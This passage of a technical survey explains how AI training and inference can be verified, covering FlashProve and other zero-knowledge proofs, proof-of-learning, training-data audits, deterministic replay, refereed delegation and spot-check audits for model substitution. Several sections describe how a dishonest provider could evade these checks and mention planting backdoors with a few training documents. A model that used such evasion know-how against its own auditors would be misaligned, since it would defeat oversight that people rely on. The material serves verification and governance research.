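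Proofs for much larger models arrived within months. In May 2026, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois gave a talk on how researchers had narrowed the gap between proving and inference over the previous two years. The organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026*, calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years. In August, the Israeli company Attestable presented a prover that handles 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on a single H100, the successor to the A100. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the prover is limited to a window of 16,000 tokens and to integer matrix multiplication, though the company calls both limits temporary.

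Anthropic published FlashProve in November. The table below compares it with the other systems. The FlashProve row draws on Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and on *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), an account of the technical report by the Chinese news outlet 智东西. The other rows come from Xia and colleagues, and a dash means their comparison gives no figure.

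| System | Model | Hardware | Prover time per token | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | One A100 | 0.39 s | Under 200 kB | — |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | Server processor | About 0.68 s | — | — |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Server processor | 0.34–0.47 s | — | 1–3.7 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Server processor | 0.69–0.94 s | — | 1–3.7 s |
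| zkAgent | GPT-2 | Server processor | About 0.30 s | — | — |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | One H100 | 0.019 s | 4.4–7.9 MiB | — |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | One H100 and 24 processor cores | 0.009 s in batches of 24; 0.057 s singly | 18.78 MB | 17–21 s |

These figures are not strictly comparable, partly because the systems count tokens differently. zkGPT's time is for one pass over 32 tokens, a count Xia and colleagues inferred, and zkLLM's is for one pass over a prompt. zkAgent's figure is per generated token, while FlashProve's counts every token in the window, including the prompt. The systems also differ in hardware, rounding, security level and length of text.

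Model size also complicates the comparison, because Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights for any one token. If Gemma 4 31B uses all of its weights, Attestable and FlashProve both need between 0.0005 and 0.0006 seconds per token for each billion weights in use. zkLLM needs 0.03 seconds, around 50 times as long, though on an older chip.

### How FlashProve works

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team worked with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare to build FlashProve, a zkSNARK that uses hash-based commitments. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing the work as "intermediate progress".

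The provider first encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. For Maverick this takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests, which averages to about 0.15 milliseconds per request. The number of requests is probably limited because every proof reveals a few positions of the encoded weights, and the random numbers that mask them can protect only a limited number of positions. A customer downloads the commitment and its proofs once, about 6.5 MB in total.

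The provider then answers requests as usual and keeps a full record of them. Later, separate hardware repeats the computation in integers, records every multiplication, rounding step and table lookup, and proves that these steps used the committed weights and produced the stated output. Customers don't have to wait for the proof, but they may act on a false answer before anyone finds out.

The customer's program checks the answer using the commitment, the input, the output and the proof. Pogorelec reports that this takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, without a GPU. The release also includes a slower verifier written in Lean, a language for formal verification. The proof hides the weights and the intermediate values but not the model's architecture. It is 18.78 MB, several thousand times larger than the text it covers, which is practical for an occasional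 check but not for every message on a phone.

Constantin reports that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. VerInf, the system that made it, ran on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, according to 智东西, so the difference in proving time is weak evidence about the two designs. The demands on the verifier are a better comparison. VerInf's proof was 93.6 GB and took 17.7 hours to check on 20 processor cores.

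Three design choices account for much of FlashProve's speed. The first takes advantage of Maverick's mixture-of-experts architecture. Many of the model's layers contain 128 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks one of them for each token. Another expert processes every token. FlashProve's prover skips the experts that didn't run, so its work per token grows with the 17 billion active weights rather than all 400 billion. It must also prove that the router picked the right expert, since a provider could otherwise use whichever expert suited it. The proof does not reveal which expert was picked.

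The prover also processes the model in segments, keeping about 232 GB of weights in the host computer's memory and loading one segment at a time onto the GPU. A single 80 GB GPU can therefore prove a model too large to fit on it, if the host has about 290 GB of memory.

Finally, the prover batches requests so that they share the queries that tie the computation to the committed weights. A single request takes about 58 seconds, while 24 together take about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds each. Larger batches are only slightly faster. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 123 tokens per second for batches of 64, compared with 111 for batches of 24, and adds that the larger size is unreliable on 80-gigabyte cards.

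### How much of an answer one proof covers

In FlashProve's main test, each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens but confirms only one token of output, the first after the prompt. The rate of 110 tokens per second includes every token in the window. The test confirmed only 24 output tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds.

The research team also ran a test that checked every token of the answer. 智东西 reports no measurable difference in proving time, which makes sense because the pass over the window already produces scores at every position. The prover confirmed about 39.1 answer tokens per second. If a batch again took 223 seconds, each window held roughly 360 answer tokens and the prompt filled the rest.

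The number of GPU-hours needed to prove a million tokens therefore depends on which tokens one counts:

| What the million tokens are | Tokens per second | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens in the window, in batches of 24 | 110 | 2.5 |
| All tokens in the window, one request at a time | 17.6 | 15.8 |
| Answer tokens, with every one checked | 39.1 | 7.1 |
| Answer tokens, with one checked per proof | 0.11 | About 2,600 |

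The third row applies to a customer who wants to know where an answer came from. If an H100 cost $3 an hour to rent, proving a million answer tokens would cost about $21.

Anthropic puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary inference. The baseline is vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, running an 8-bit floating-point version of Maverick on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving a batch of 24 took about 72 times as long as processing the same requests with vLLM, and about 94 times as long as vLLM at the heaviest load tested. At the lower ratio, vLLM would process a million tokens in about two GPU-minutes. The baseline measures prefill, in which a model processes many tokens at once. Generating an answer token by token usually takes more GPU time per token, so the overhead relative to the total GPU time for an answer is probably smaller.

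The limit of 1,024 tokens rules out most commercial use. The prompt and answer together can be only about 750 English words, whereas leading models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. Long documents, long conversations and the reasoning that precedes a difficult answer would not fit. A provider could split a long text into windows, but a proof for one window would not show how the model responds to the whole text, because each token depends on everything before it.

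The researchers made FlashProve's integer model from a third party's 4-bit version of Maverick. In one of Anthropic's examples, the floating-point model gives a boiling time of 7 minutes and the integer model gives 8. When a served answer and a proved answer differ like this, the customer cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether someone tampered with the text. At the disagreement rates Solberg reports, a 360-token answer from an honest floating-point service would contain 24 to 34 mismatches, and an attacker who needed to change only one digit could hide the change among them.

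The proof also depends on the decoding rule. In the tests, the model always chooses the token with the highest score. Most chat services instead pick tokens at random, so an honestly produced answer from one of them would fail the check. According to Song, FlashProve can also handle random choices made from a fixed seed, a starting number that determines all of them. The customer then needs some assurance that the provider did not try many seeds and keep the answer it liked best.

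### What the proofs could be useful for

Razzaq lists four uses that Anthropic proposes: checking the origin of a text, detecting tampered servers, enforcing rules about which models a provider may serve, and confirming that hardware is running inference.

Cryptographic proofs are best suited to checking which model produced a text. Customers of a routing service could confirm that an answer came from the model they were billed for, and outside evaluators could confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. Anthropic also suggests using proofs to document an unsuccessful search, such as one in which a certain model used at least a million tokens looking for flaws in a software update and found none. With about 360 answer tokens per window, this would need around 2,750 proofs, requiring 52 GB and about seven GPU-hours. But each proof would cover a separate short attempt limited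 to a few pages of text, and many flaws can only be seen by reading much more of the program at once.

Detecting a tampered server is mainly useful to the provider itself. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who alters the stream of tokens on its way to the user. If the provider runs its proofs on hardware separate from the compromised server, it would find that the committed model does not produce the altered text. The provider would find this only afterwards, too late to recall secrets already leaked through the answers. It would also need a record that the attacker could not change.

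A regulator could compare the commitment in each proof with a list of approved models. This would confirm that the proved answers came from approved models, but a provider could run an unapproved model and not make proofs for its answers. The check would work only if customers or inspectors had a right to a proof for any answer.

The fourth use is in proposals to slow AI development by reserving some computing hardware for inference, so that companies cannot use it to train stronger models. Under such a rule, a company could submit proofs of the inference it ran in a given period. As 智东西 points out, these would show that the inference took place but would not rule out training at the same time. Song's description of proofs of inference suggests that they also don't identify the chip that did the computation, since they show only that the provider has a record of a correct one. A regulator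 would therefore also need to know how many chips the company has and how much of their time the proved inference took.

### Who would pay for it

When Anthropic released FlashProve, one commenter on X asked who would pay so much for proofs. The objection is strong for a provider that proves every answer. Proving takes 72 times as much GPU time as inference, so more than 98% of the provider's computing would go into proofs.

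A provider could instead prove a random sample of answers. Song proposes this for FlashProve-Next and suggests proving at most 1% of them. On a small model, FlashProve-Next's overhead is about 103 times the inference itself. With FlashProve's overhead, proving even 1% of answers would take 72% to 94% as much GPU time as the inference FlashProve was compared with. A large service would probably find that too expensive as well.

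But the sample does not have to grow with the service. If a provider substitutes another model on a fraction f of its answers and an auditor checks n answers at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If a service substitutes another model on 1% of its answers, an auditor who checks 300 random answers has about a 95% chance of detecting at least one substitution. At 9.3 seconds per proof, 300 proofs take about 47 minutes on one H100, however many answers the service gives. To detect substitution on 0.1% of answers with the same confidence, the auditor needs 3,000 proofs, which take just under eight hours. The overhead is therefore a serious objection to proving every answer, but not to auditing a sample.

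The calculation assumes that the provider cannot tell in advance which answers the auditor will draw. Song has the provider commit to its answers before the draw. A missing proof must also count as a failure, because a dishonest provider would otherwise report a technical fault whenever the auditor drew an answer from a substituted model. This rule penalizes an honest provider that serves a floating-point model, since it will sometimes be unable to prove a genuine answer. Song adds that such failures leak information, because whether a proof succeeds depends on the model's hidden intermediate values.

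Privacy is another difficulty, because FlashProve hides the weights from the verifier but not the conversation. An auditor who sampled from all answers would therefore read customers' messages. Auditors could avoid this by sending their own questions from ordinary accounts and asking for the proofs later, as long as the provider did not recognise the accounts.

A sample gives evidence about a service as a whole but very little about any single answer. If a provider substituted the model only once, for one important customer, a 1% sample would miss it 99% of the time. That customer would need a proof of that answer. Because FlashProve works from stored records, the provider could produce the proof on request, using about a minute of GPU time.

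### What the statement leaves out

A FlashProve proof covers one input, one output and one set of committed weights. A commercial answer usually depends on more than the customer's question. Providers add a system prompt, which contains instructions the customer doesn't see, and many models write long hidden reasoning before the visible answer. The verifier needs the exact input to check a proof, so the customer can't check it if the provider keeps part of the input secret. If the provider instead proves a run without the secret part, the proof covers a different computation from the one that produced the answer. The secret part can change the answer even when the weights stay the same. For example, a system prompt could tell the model to recommend a sponsor's products.

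Song designed FlashProve-Next to close this gap. The provider commits to the hidden instructions together with the weights, and the proof covers the hidden reasoning without revealing it. In one test, the full text contained 11 tokens of hidden instructions, a 15-token question, 116 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 10-token answer, so a customer would have seen only 25 of the 152 tokens. The model had 600 million weights, and the proof took 3,878 seconds on a consumer graphics card, about 1,000 times as long as generating the answer. A later version took about 570 seconds for another answer, on a larger chip and with about half as many random samples. Such a proof would show customers only that the provider used the instructions it had committed to, not what those instructions were.

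Tools raise a similar problem, because the results of a web search or a program become part of the model's input. A proof doesn't show that this input is genuine, so a provider could insert invented search results and still prove that the committed model wrote the answer. The proof also doesn't cover other software around the model, such as a filter that blocks some answers or a second model that shortens the reasoning for display. A provider could commit to each additional model and prove its output separately, but this would take more computation.

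FlashProve checks the router inside Maverick, but many services also have a router in front of their models, which sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. A proof can show that an answer came from the weights that match a certain commitment, but not that the service followed its advertised rule in choosing that model. The customer must also trust the provider that the commitment belongs to the model it advertises, because the proof does not connect the commitment with a product name.

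The fingerprint also does not show that the weights amount to a large model. Song cites a result called Hollow-LLM about systems that, like FlashProve, publish the architecture and hide the weights. In such a system, a provider could commit to a nominal 400-billion-weight model in which most of the weights are zero or follow a simple pattern, and then take shortcuts in the computation. Every proof would be valid, because the committed weights did produce the answers. Ruling this out requires evidence of what the committed model can do, such as proofs of its test scores.

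A valid proof also does not mean that the answer is true. In the boiling-time example, a provider could prove that the integer model chose 8 minutes, but a cook would still have to check whether 8 minutes is right.

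## Checking training and inference by repeating part of the work

An auditor who has the right inputs can check a computation by repeating part of it. The hard part is deciding what counts as a match. Two honest runs of the same program often end with different weights, and any allowance for these differences also makes forgery easier.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted developers to be able to show that they had done the work of training a model. They had in mind ownership disputes over stolen models, and training runs shared among computers that don't trust each other. During training, the developer logs:

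- the weights after every k steps, as checkpoints
- which training examples went into each step
- a hash of those examples
- settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights

The developer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date. The verifier first runs a statistical test to check whether the starting weights look like random numbers from the declared distribution. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof-of-learning.

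The verifier then calculates how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and selects the largest moves in each epoch, which is one pass through the training data. For each selected interval, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the k steps with the logged examples and settings, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The interval passes if

d(W′<sub>t+k</sub>, W<sub>t+k</sub>) ≤ δ

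Here W′ is the recomputed weights, W is the logged weights, d is a measure of distance and δ is the tolerance. Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest moves because honest training changes the weights gradually, while a forger who joins two unrelated logs leaves a sudden jump. In their tests, checking only the largest move in each epoch was enough to find such a jump. With 390 steps in an epoch, checking one random step per epoch would have found it about once in 390 attempts.

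The tolerance is necessary because training has the same rounding differences as inference, and each step passes its errors on to the next. To measure the effect, Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers for 78,000 steps each and then repeated the training. They measured the distance between the repeated and original models on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. For the smaller classifier, the distance was about 0.001 when they repeated one step at a time from the logged weights, and about 0.96 when they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and the same order of examples. Deterministic software settings only reduced the 0.96 to 0.57, and they made training slower and the classifier less accurate.

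Short intervals between checkpoints allow a strict tolerance but take more storage. Saving one checkpoint per epoch still kept the error well below 1, and developers commonly save them that often anyway.

Proof-of-learning was supposed to be secure because forging a log would take at least as much computation as training the model. Jia and colleagues gave theoretical and experimental reasons why a forger could not save computation by working backwards from the finished weights, but they did not prove this and called it a conjecture. Later work, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), which Jia and Yaghini co-wrote, showed that a forger can fake a log with less computation than training takes. A log that passes the check therefore no longer shows that its owner did the training, though a log that fails is still good evidence that something is wrong.

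### Testing whether the declared data fits the weights

Proof-of-learning was also meant only to stop forgers who use less compute than the original trainer. A developer that wants to hide what it trained on may be willing to use more. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore set a stricter goal, Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer gives an auditor a transcript containing the data, code and checkpoints, and the auditor tests whether this data could have produced the model's weights.

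One safeguard is to derive the random seed of the run from the data:

s = H( H(d<sub>1</sub>) ‖ H(d<sub>2</sub>) ‖ … ‖ H(d<sub>n</sub>) ‖ r )

The d's are the training documents and r is a random number that the developer chooses. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one letter in one document changes the seed and reshuffles the documents, so the developer cannot write documents to push the weights in a chosen direction at a chosen point in training.

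The auditor also uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. Choi and colleagues measure this as

M(d, W) = (average loss on texts kept out of training) − (loss on document d)

Loss is the error of the model's predictions. If the loss on d matches the average before training on d and is 0.2 below it afterwards, M rises from 0 to 0.2. M then falls as training continues. In an honest transcript, M should peak for each group of documents at the checkpoint just after the model trained on them.

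Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a 124-million-weight GPT-2, which they trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and in Pythia models of up to a billion weights. It was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training. When they joined the first part of one run to the later part of another, the final model showed no memorization of the documents from the first part. The test could also distinguish a segment trained on all its documents from one that left out just 5% of them. It uses only about 1% of the documents and about 1.3% as much computation as training, plus the computation needed to retrain any suspicious segments.

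Undeclared documents are harder to find, because the auditor cannot test the model's memory of a text without having the text. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one segment, the weights moved unusually far, and retraining the segment exposed the difference. A modest addition to a few segments would escape notice. Choi and colleagues say the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved the related problem of verifying that a developer did not use a given dataset.

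The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because the model generates much of its own data during training and developers can't fix that data in advance. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning in later training phases, so a transcript of this kind would leave out an important part of how a current model was trained.

### Making two runs agree exactly

If honest runs agreed to the last bit, an auditor could compare hashes instead of allowing a tolerance. Most training software has a deterministic mode, but it only makes a program repeat exactly on the same machine. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists what still differs between machines besides the order of addition. Some programs calculate a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's graphics chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default.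 The same random seed also gives different random numbers on different chips.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) has the auditor copy the trainer's rounding. The trainer calculates in 64-bit numbers and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences between chips' results. Differences can remain when a value is close to a rounding boundary. If the trainer's chip gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3, and the two runs begin to diverge. The trainer therefore logs "down" for this value, and the auditor rounds down too.

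With this method, Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip for an image classifier and a fine-tuned GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The GPT-2 log took about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor needed only about 20 of its entries. A dishonest trainer could choose the rounding directions, but this would only let it pick among models that differ in a few roundings. Srivastava and colleagues argue that such small differences could not introduce an arbitrary backdoor, and leave a full analysis to future work.

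The alternative is to make every chip follow the same order of operations. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with RepOps, a software library from the company Gensyn. With RepOps, training a Llama model with a billion weights took 67% longer than with standard software on an A100, and almost five times as long on an older, smaller chip.

### Settling a dispute over one step

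Exact repetition allows a judge with an ordinary computer to settle a dispute about a very large computation. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, an auditor repeats the whole training run and challenges the trainer if the hashes of their final weights differ. The scheme is "optimistic" because everyone accepts the trainer's result unless somebody challenges it. In Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's refereed delegation, the customer gives the same job to two providers from the start. In both cases, the judge looks for a step where the two parties agree on the weights before it but not after it.

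Suppose providers A and B each run 1,024 training steps from the same starting weights and report different results. A is honest, and B made a change at step 700. The judge asks both for the hash of their weights halfway through the disputed steps. If the hashes match, the judge repeats this with the second half, and otherwise with the first half.

| Round | Weights compared after step | Hashes | Steps still in dispute |
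|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Match | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Differ | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Match | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | Differ | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Match | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Match | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Match | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | Differ | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Match | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Match | 700 |

After ten rounds, the judge obtains the weights after step 699 from either provider, checks them against the hash both gave, and runs step 700. The result matches A's hash and not B's. B cannot avoid this by lying about earlier hashes, because any hash B shares with A belongs to weights that A computed honestly, and running the next step correctly from those weights always gives A's next result. Each extra round doubles the length of run the judge can handle, so 20 rounds are enough for about a million steps.

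In Verde, Arun and colleagues use fewer rounds, because providers would otherwise have to save or recompute many training states. A single hash of the full training state of an 8-billion-weight model took about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip. Each provider sends a list of hashes in each round, then repeats only the interval where the lists diverge, saving more closely spaced checkpoints within it. With 32 intervals per round, the example above would take two rounds instead of ten. With 20 intervals per round, a provider repeats less than 6% of its training during a dispute and stores a few hundred gigabytes for an 8-billion-weight model.

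A judge with little computing power still can't recompute a whole step of a large model, so Verde continues the search within the step. The providers compare hashes for each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the judge recomputes only the first operation whose hashes differ. This takes around a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The customer pays for two runs plus the slowdown from RepOps, or about 3.3 times the normal cost for the billion-weight model on an A100. One honest provider guarantees the right result, however many others are dishonest. If all the providers collude or use the same faulty data centre, they may agree on a wrong result, and the judge will never examine it. An outsider who sees only the verdict has to trust that at least one provider was honest, so Xia and colleagues do not count the method as publicly verifiable by a single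 party.

### A training run that anyone can repeat

Gensyn opened a complete pre-training run, Open-1B, to the public. The model has 1.6 billion weights, and 48 H100 chips trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps over about 28 days. Donaghy and colleagues published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Their audit program repeats a step on a single machine, which can be an Apple laptop or a computer with an ordinary processor. It computes each of the 48 chips' share of the step in turn and adds the results in the same order as the cluster did.

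A typical step took the cluster 28 seconds, so one H100 would need roughly 20 minutes to repeat it and more than three years to repeat the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps. A random sample of 300 steps would expose a developer that cheated throughout, but it would have less than a 0.4% chance of including one particular altered step. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. To rule out a backdoor, the volunteers have to check every step, and anyone relying on their work needs to know that they ran the checks. A fault in RepOps would also go unnoticed, because it would affect the original run and the repetition in the same way.

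Exact agreement across so many kinds of hardware slows training. On the full cluster, training ran about five times slower than with well-optimised standard software. Partly for this reason, Open-1B was trained on only a tenth as many tokens as the comparable open model OLMo 2 1B, and it averaged 50.1 on ten tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, reports a much smaller slowdown of 9% to 13%. It reproduced all 2,100 steps it tested, on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, and raised no false alarms on 15,000 honest records.

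### Spot checks of inference

Repeating inference takes much less computation than repeating training, but rounding causes the same problem. *Hawkeye* (2026) considers an auditor who reruns a language model on an ordinary processor to check the next token, and aims to reproduce the graphics chip's rounding on that processor.

Anchuri and colleagues check an answer without rerunning the model. The provider uses a Merkle tree to commit to every activation it computed for the answer. The verifier picks one number at random from the output layer and asks for the activations and weights that produced it. If the activations are 4 and 1 and the weights are 3 and 5, the weighted sum must be 4 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 17 before the layer's final function is applied. The verifier then picks one of those activations at random, checks how the layer below produced it, and continues this way down to the customer's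 input.

The path has to run through the whole model because two models given the same input tend to differ mainly in their later layers. A check of one randomly chosen number in an early layer would probably pass even if the answer was false. The path also ends at the input, which the provider cannot change.

This reduces the provider's extra work from minutes to milliseconds, though the proofs are somewhat larger than those of cryptographic systems. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama 2 7B, the check always detected substitutes that behaved very differently from the promised model. The security claim covers only substitutes of this kind, so a lightly quantised copy might pass. Anchuri and colleagues also tried several ways of constructing false activations. None worked, but they offer this only as experimental support for a conjecture. They consider the method best suited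 to providers that answer many requests and would face a penalty if caught.

Quantisation is hard to detect in a single answer. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing randomly chosen requests, detected at least 1.3% of quantised answers and more than 40% of answers from a substituted model, with a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests and each check has only a 1% chance of detecting a false answer, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching the provider. The chance of wrongly accusing an honest provider over 3,000 checks would be at most about 3%.

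Fingerprint tests like the one used on resellers are weaker evidence, but customers can run them without access to any weights. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that needs only single-token answers. When language models are asked to choose at random, they pick some answers more often than others, and this bias differs between models, so the distribution of answers can identify the model. The paper cites an earlier audit in which a third of the services offering Llama models deviated from the published weights.

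*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the number of questions needed for such an audit as

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution, ε is the share of answers that come from the substitute, and q is the chance that one such answer reveals the substitution. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the auditor needs 60 questions. In tests of a small Qwen model stored in 4 bits instead of 16, q depended strongly on the question, and only some questions exposed the change more often than the false-alarm rate of about 5%. For an open model, anyone can produce the genuine answers for comparison. For a closed model, the auditor has to get them from the developer's own service, so the test can expose a dishonest reseller but not a developer that has quietly changed the model everywhere.

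### Who has the weights and the data

Most of these checks require material that the developers of closed models keep secret:

| Check | What the checker needs |
|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Checkpoints, settings and the training examples for the repeated intervals |
| Proof-of-Training-Data | All data, code and checkpoints, and hardware that can retrain segments |
| Optimistic training | The data, settings and rounding log, and enough computing power for the whole run |
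| Refereed delegation | For the providers, everything needed for the run; for the judge, the model's specification, the starting weights, the training data and the inputs to one disputed operation |
| Anchuri and colleagues' path check | A commitment to the weights, and the weights and activations along the chosen paths |
| Comparison of answers | Access to the service and to genuine answers from the model |

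A customer could run the path check without holding the whole model, but every check reveals some of the weights. Anchuri and colleagues say a zero-knowledge version is possible. For the training checks, a closed developer would have to choose auditors and bind them to secrecy. Choi and colleagues suggest the developer could give the auditor only hashes at first, then supply the data and weights later on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Repeating the work inside a trusted execution environment would be another way to keep the data and weights secret.

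In all these arrangements, the public still depends on the auditor's report. Open-1B avoids this because everything about it is published, but few commercial developers would accept that. A closed developer could instead provide a zero-knowledge proof of the training steps.

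## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A developer that won't let outsiders repeat its training can instead prove in zero knowledge that it carried out the training steps correctly. Researchers have built such proofs for small neural networks and for single fine-tuning steps on models with up to 13 billion weights. So far there is only a design for proving the pre-training of a large language model, and it would prove a small random sample of the steps.

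### What a step proof must show

A proof of training, as Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) define it in *ZKBoost*, establishes three equations:

C<sub>M</sub> = Com(M; r), C<sub>D</sub> = Com(D; ρ), M = Train(D)

The two commitments and the training procedure are public. The model M, the dataset D, and the random numbers r and ρ that hide them are secret.

A prover can work through training one step at a time. Suppose a tiny model has the weights 3 and 5, and a training example has the inputs 4 and 1 and the correct answer 15. The proof of one step has to cover four things:

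1. **Batch.** The example is the one that the committed dataset and a committed random seed prescribe for this step.
2. **Forward pass.** The model predicts 3 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 17, so its error is 2.
3. **Gradients.** Multiplying the error by each input gives 8 and 2, which measure how strongly each weight contributes to the error.
4. **Update.** With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weights are 3 − 0.08 = 2.92 and 5 − 0.02 = 4.98. The model would now predict 16.66, which is closer to 15.

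In a full-size model, the forward pass multiplies a table of activations X by a table of weights W to get an output Y. Training adds two more products for each of these:

G<sub>W</sub> = X<sup>T</sup>G<sub>Y</sub> and G<sub>X</sub> = G<sub>Y</sub>W<sup>T</sup>

G<sub>Y</sub> is the gradient for the output, and T swaps a matrix's rows and columns. G<sub>W</sub> determines how to change the weights, and G<sub>X</sub> passes the error back to the layer below. Each entry in the three matrix products is a sum of products, so sumcheck can handle them. The non-linear functions need another lookup table for their slopes. Most large models are trained with an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients, which the proof has to carry from one step to the next.

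Rounding is a bigger problem in training than in inference. If the weights are multiples of 0.02, an update of 0.001 rounds to zero and the model never learns from it. Xia and colleagues list as an open question whether the integer formats that suit provers are accurate enough for training.

### Folding the steps into one certificate

A developer could publish a separate proof for every training step. The verifier would check each proof and confirm that the weights at the end of one step have the same commitment as the weights at the start of the next. This becomes impractical for long runs because the download size and checking time grow with the number of steps.

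*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which uses recursion instead. Each proof after the first shows that its training step was correct and that the verifier's program accepts the previous proof. The last proof therefore covers the entire run, and the developer can discard the earlier ones. It is 1.36 MB and takes 103 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps, which the developer doesn't have to fix in advance.

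Recursion keeps the verifier's work constant, but the prover still has to prove every step.

### The scale reached so far

According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Garg and colleagues formulated the idea of a zero-knowledge proof of training. Their 2023 work covered logistic regression, a simple model that turns one weighted sum into a probability. Kaizen extended the idea to deep networks in 2024, and *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) extended it to recurrent networks, which process a text one piece at a time.

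VeriLoRA, which Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) first described in *zkLoRA*, works on much larger models because it proves low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of training that takes less computation. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the correction could be the product of two tables of 4,096 by 8, which leaves about 65,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. The proof still has to cover the forward pass through the whole model and the backward pass that carries the error through every layer.

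| System | Model | Proving time per step | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10 million weights, batches of 16 | 22 minutes | 0.1 s for the whole run |
| SUMMER | Recurrent text model, 12 million weights | 70 s | 0.02 s for the whole run |
| VeriLoRA | Language models, 3–13 billion weights, LoRA only, batches of one | 2–4 minutes, plus 2.6–9.2 minutes for commitments | 1.9–3.7 s per step |
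| VFT | Language model of unstated size, LoRA only | 17–31 s | Under 0.2 s |

Kaizen's time comes from the February 2024 version of its paper. VFT's time comes from Xia and colleagues, who also say that VFT's step proofs can be folded into one certificate.

The proving times quoted for VeriLoRA often leave out the commitments, which take longer to compute than the proof. With both included, a modest fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would occupy one A100 for 32 to 93 days, even with a single text in each batch, and the commitments would take up 1.4 to 2.3 terabytes. In Liao and colleagues' protocol, the developer draws each batch before the three phases that the proofs cover (forward pass, gradients and update), so a customer who wants to know that the developer used the right data needs a separate proof.

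### Proving the result instead of the steps

For some simple models, the prover does not have to prove each training step. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to prove instead that the finished model is close to the best possible one for the committed data. The method requires a convex problem, in which the error forms a single valley with one lowest point.

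A one-weight model shows why this can work. Suppose its error is 2(w − 5)², so the slope at w is 4(w − 5). At w = 5.01 the slope is 0.04. A verifier who doesn't know the weight that minimizes the error, but knows that the slope changes by at least 4 per unit of w, can conclude that that weight is at most 0.04/4 = 0.01 away. Calculating the slope takes one pass over the data, however many steps the developer trained for, and the statement in Tan and colleagues' method likewise stays the same size.

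The method is meant mainly to limit manipulation of the random seed, rather than to save time. A developer usually chooses the seed for training and can pick one that leads to a biased model. A proof of every training step would still be valid, because the developer did follow the procedure. Proving that the model is close to the optimum leaves much less room for this manipulation, because the optimum doesn't depend on the seed.

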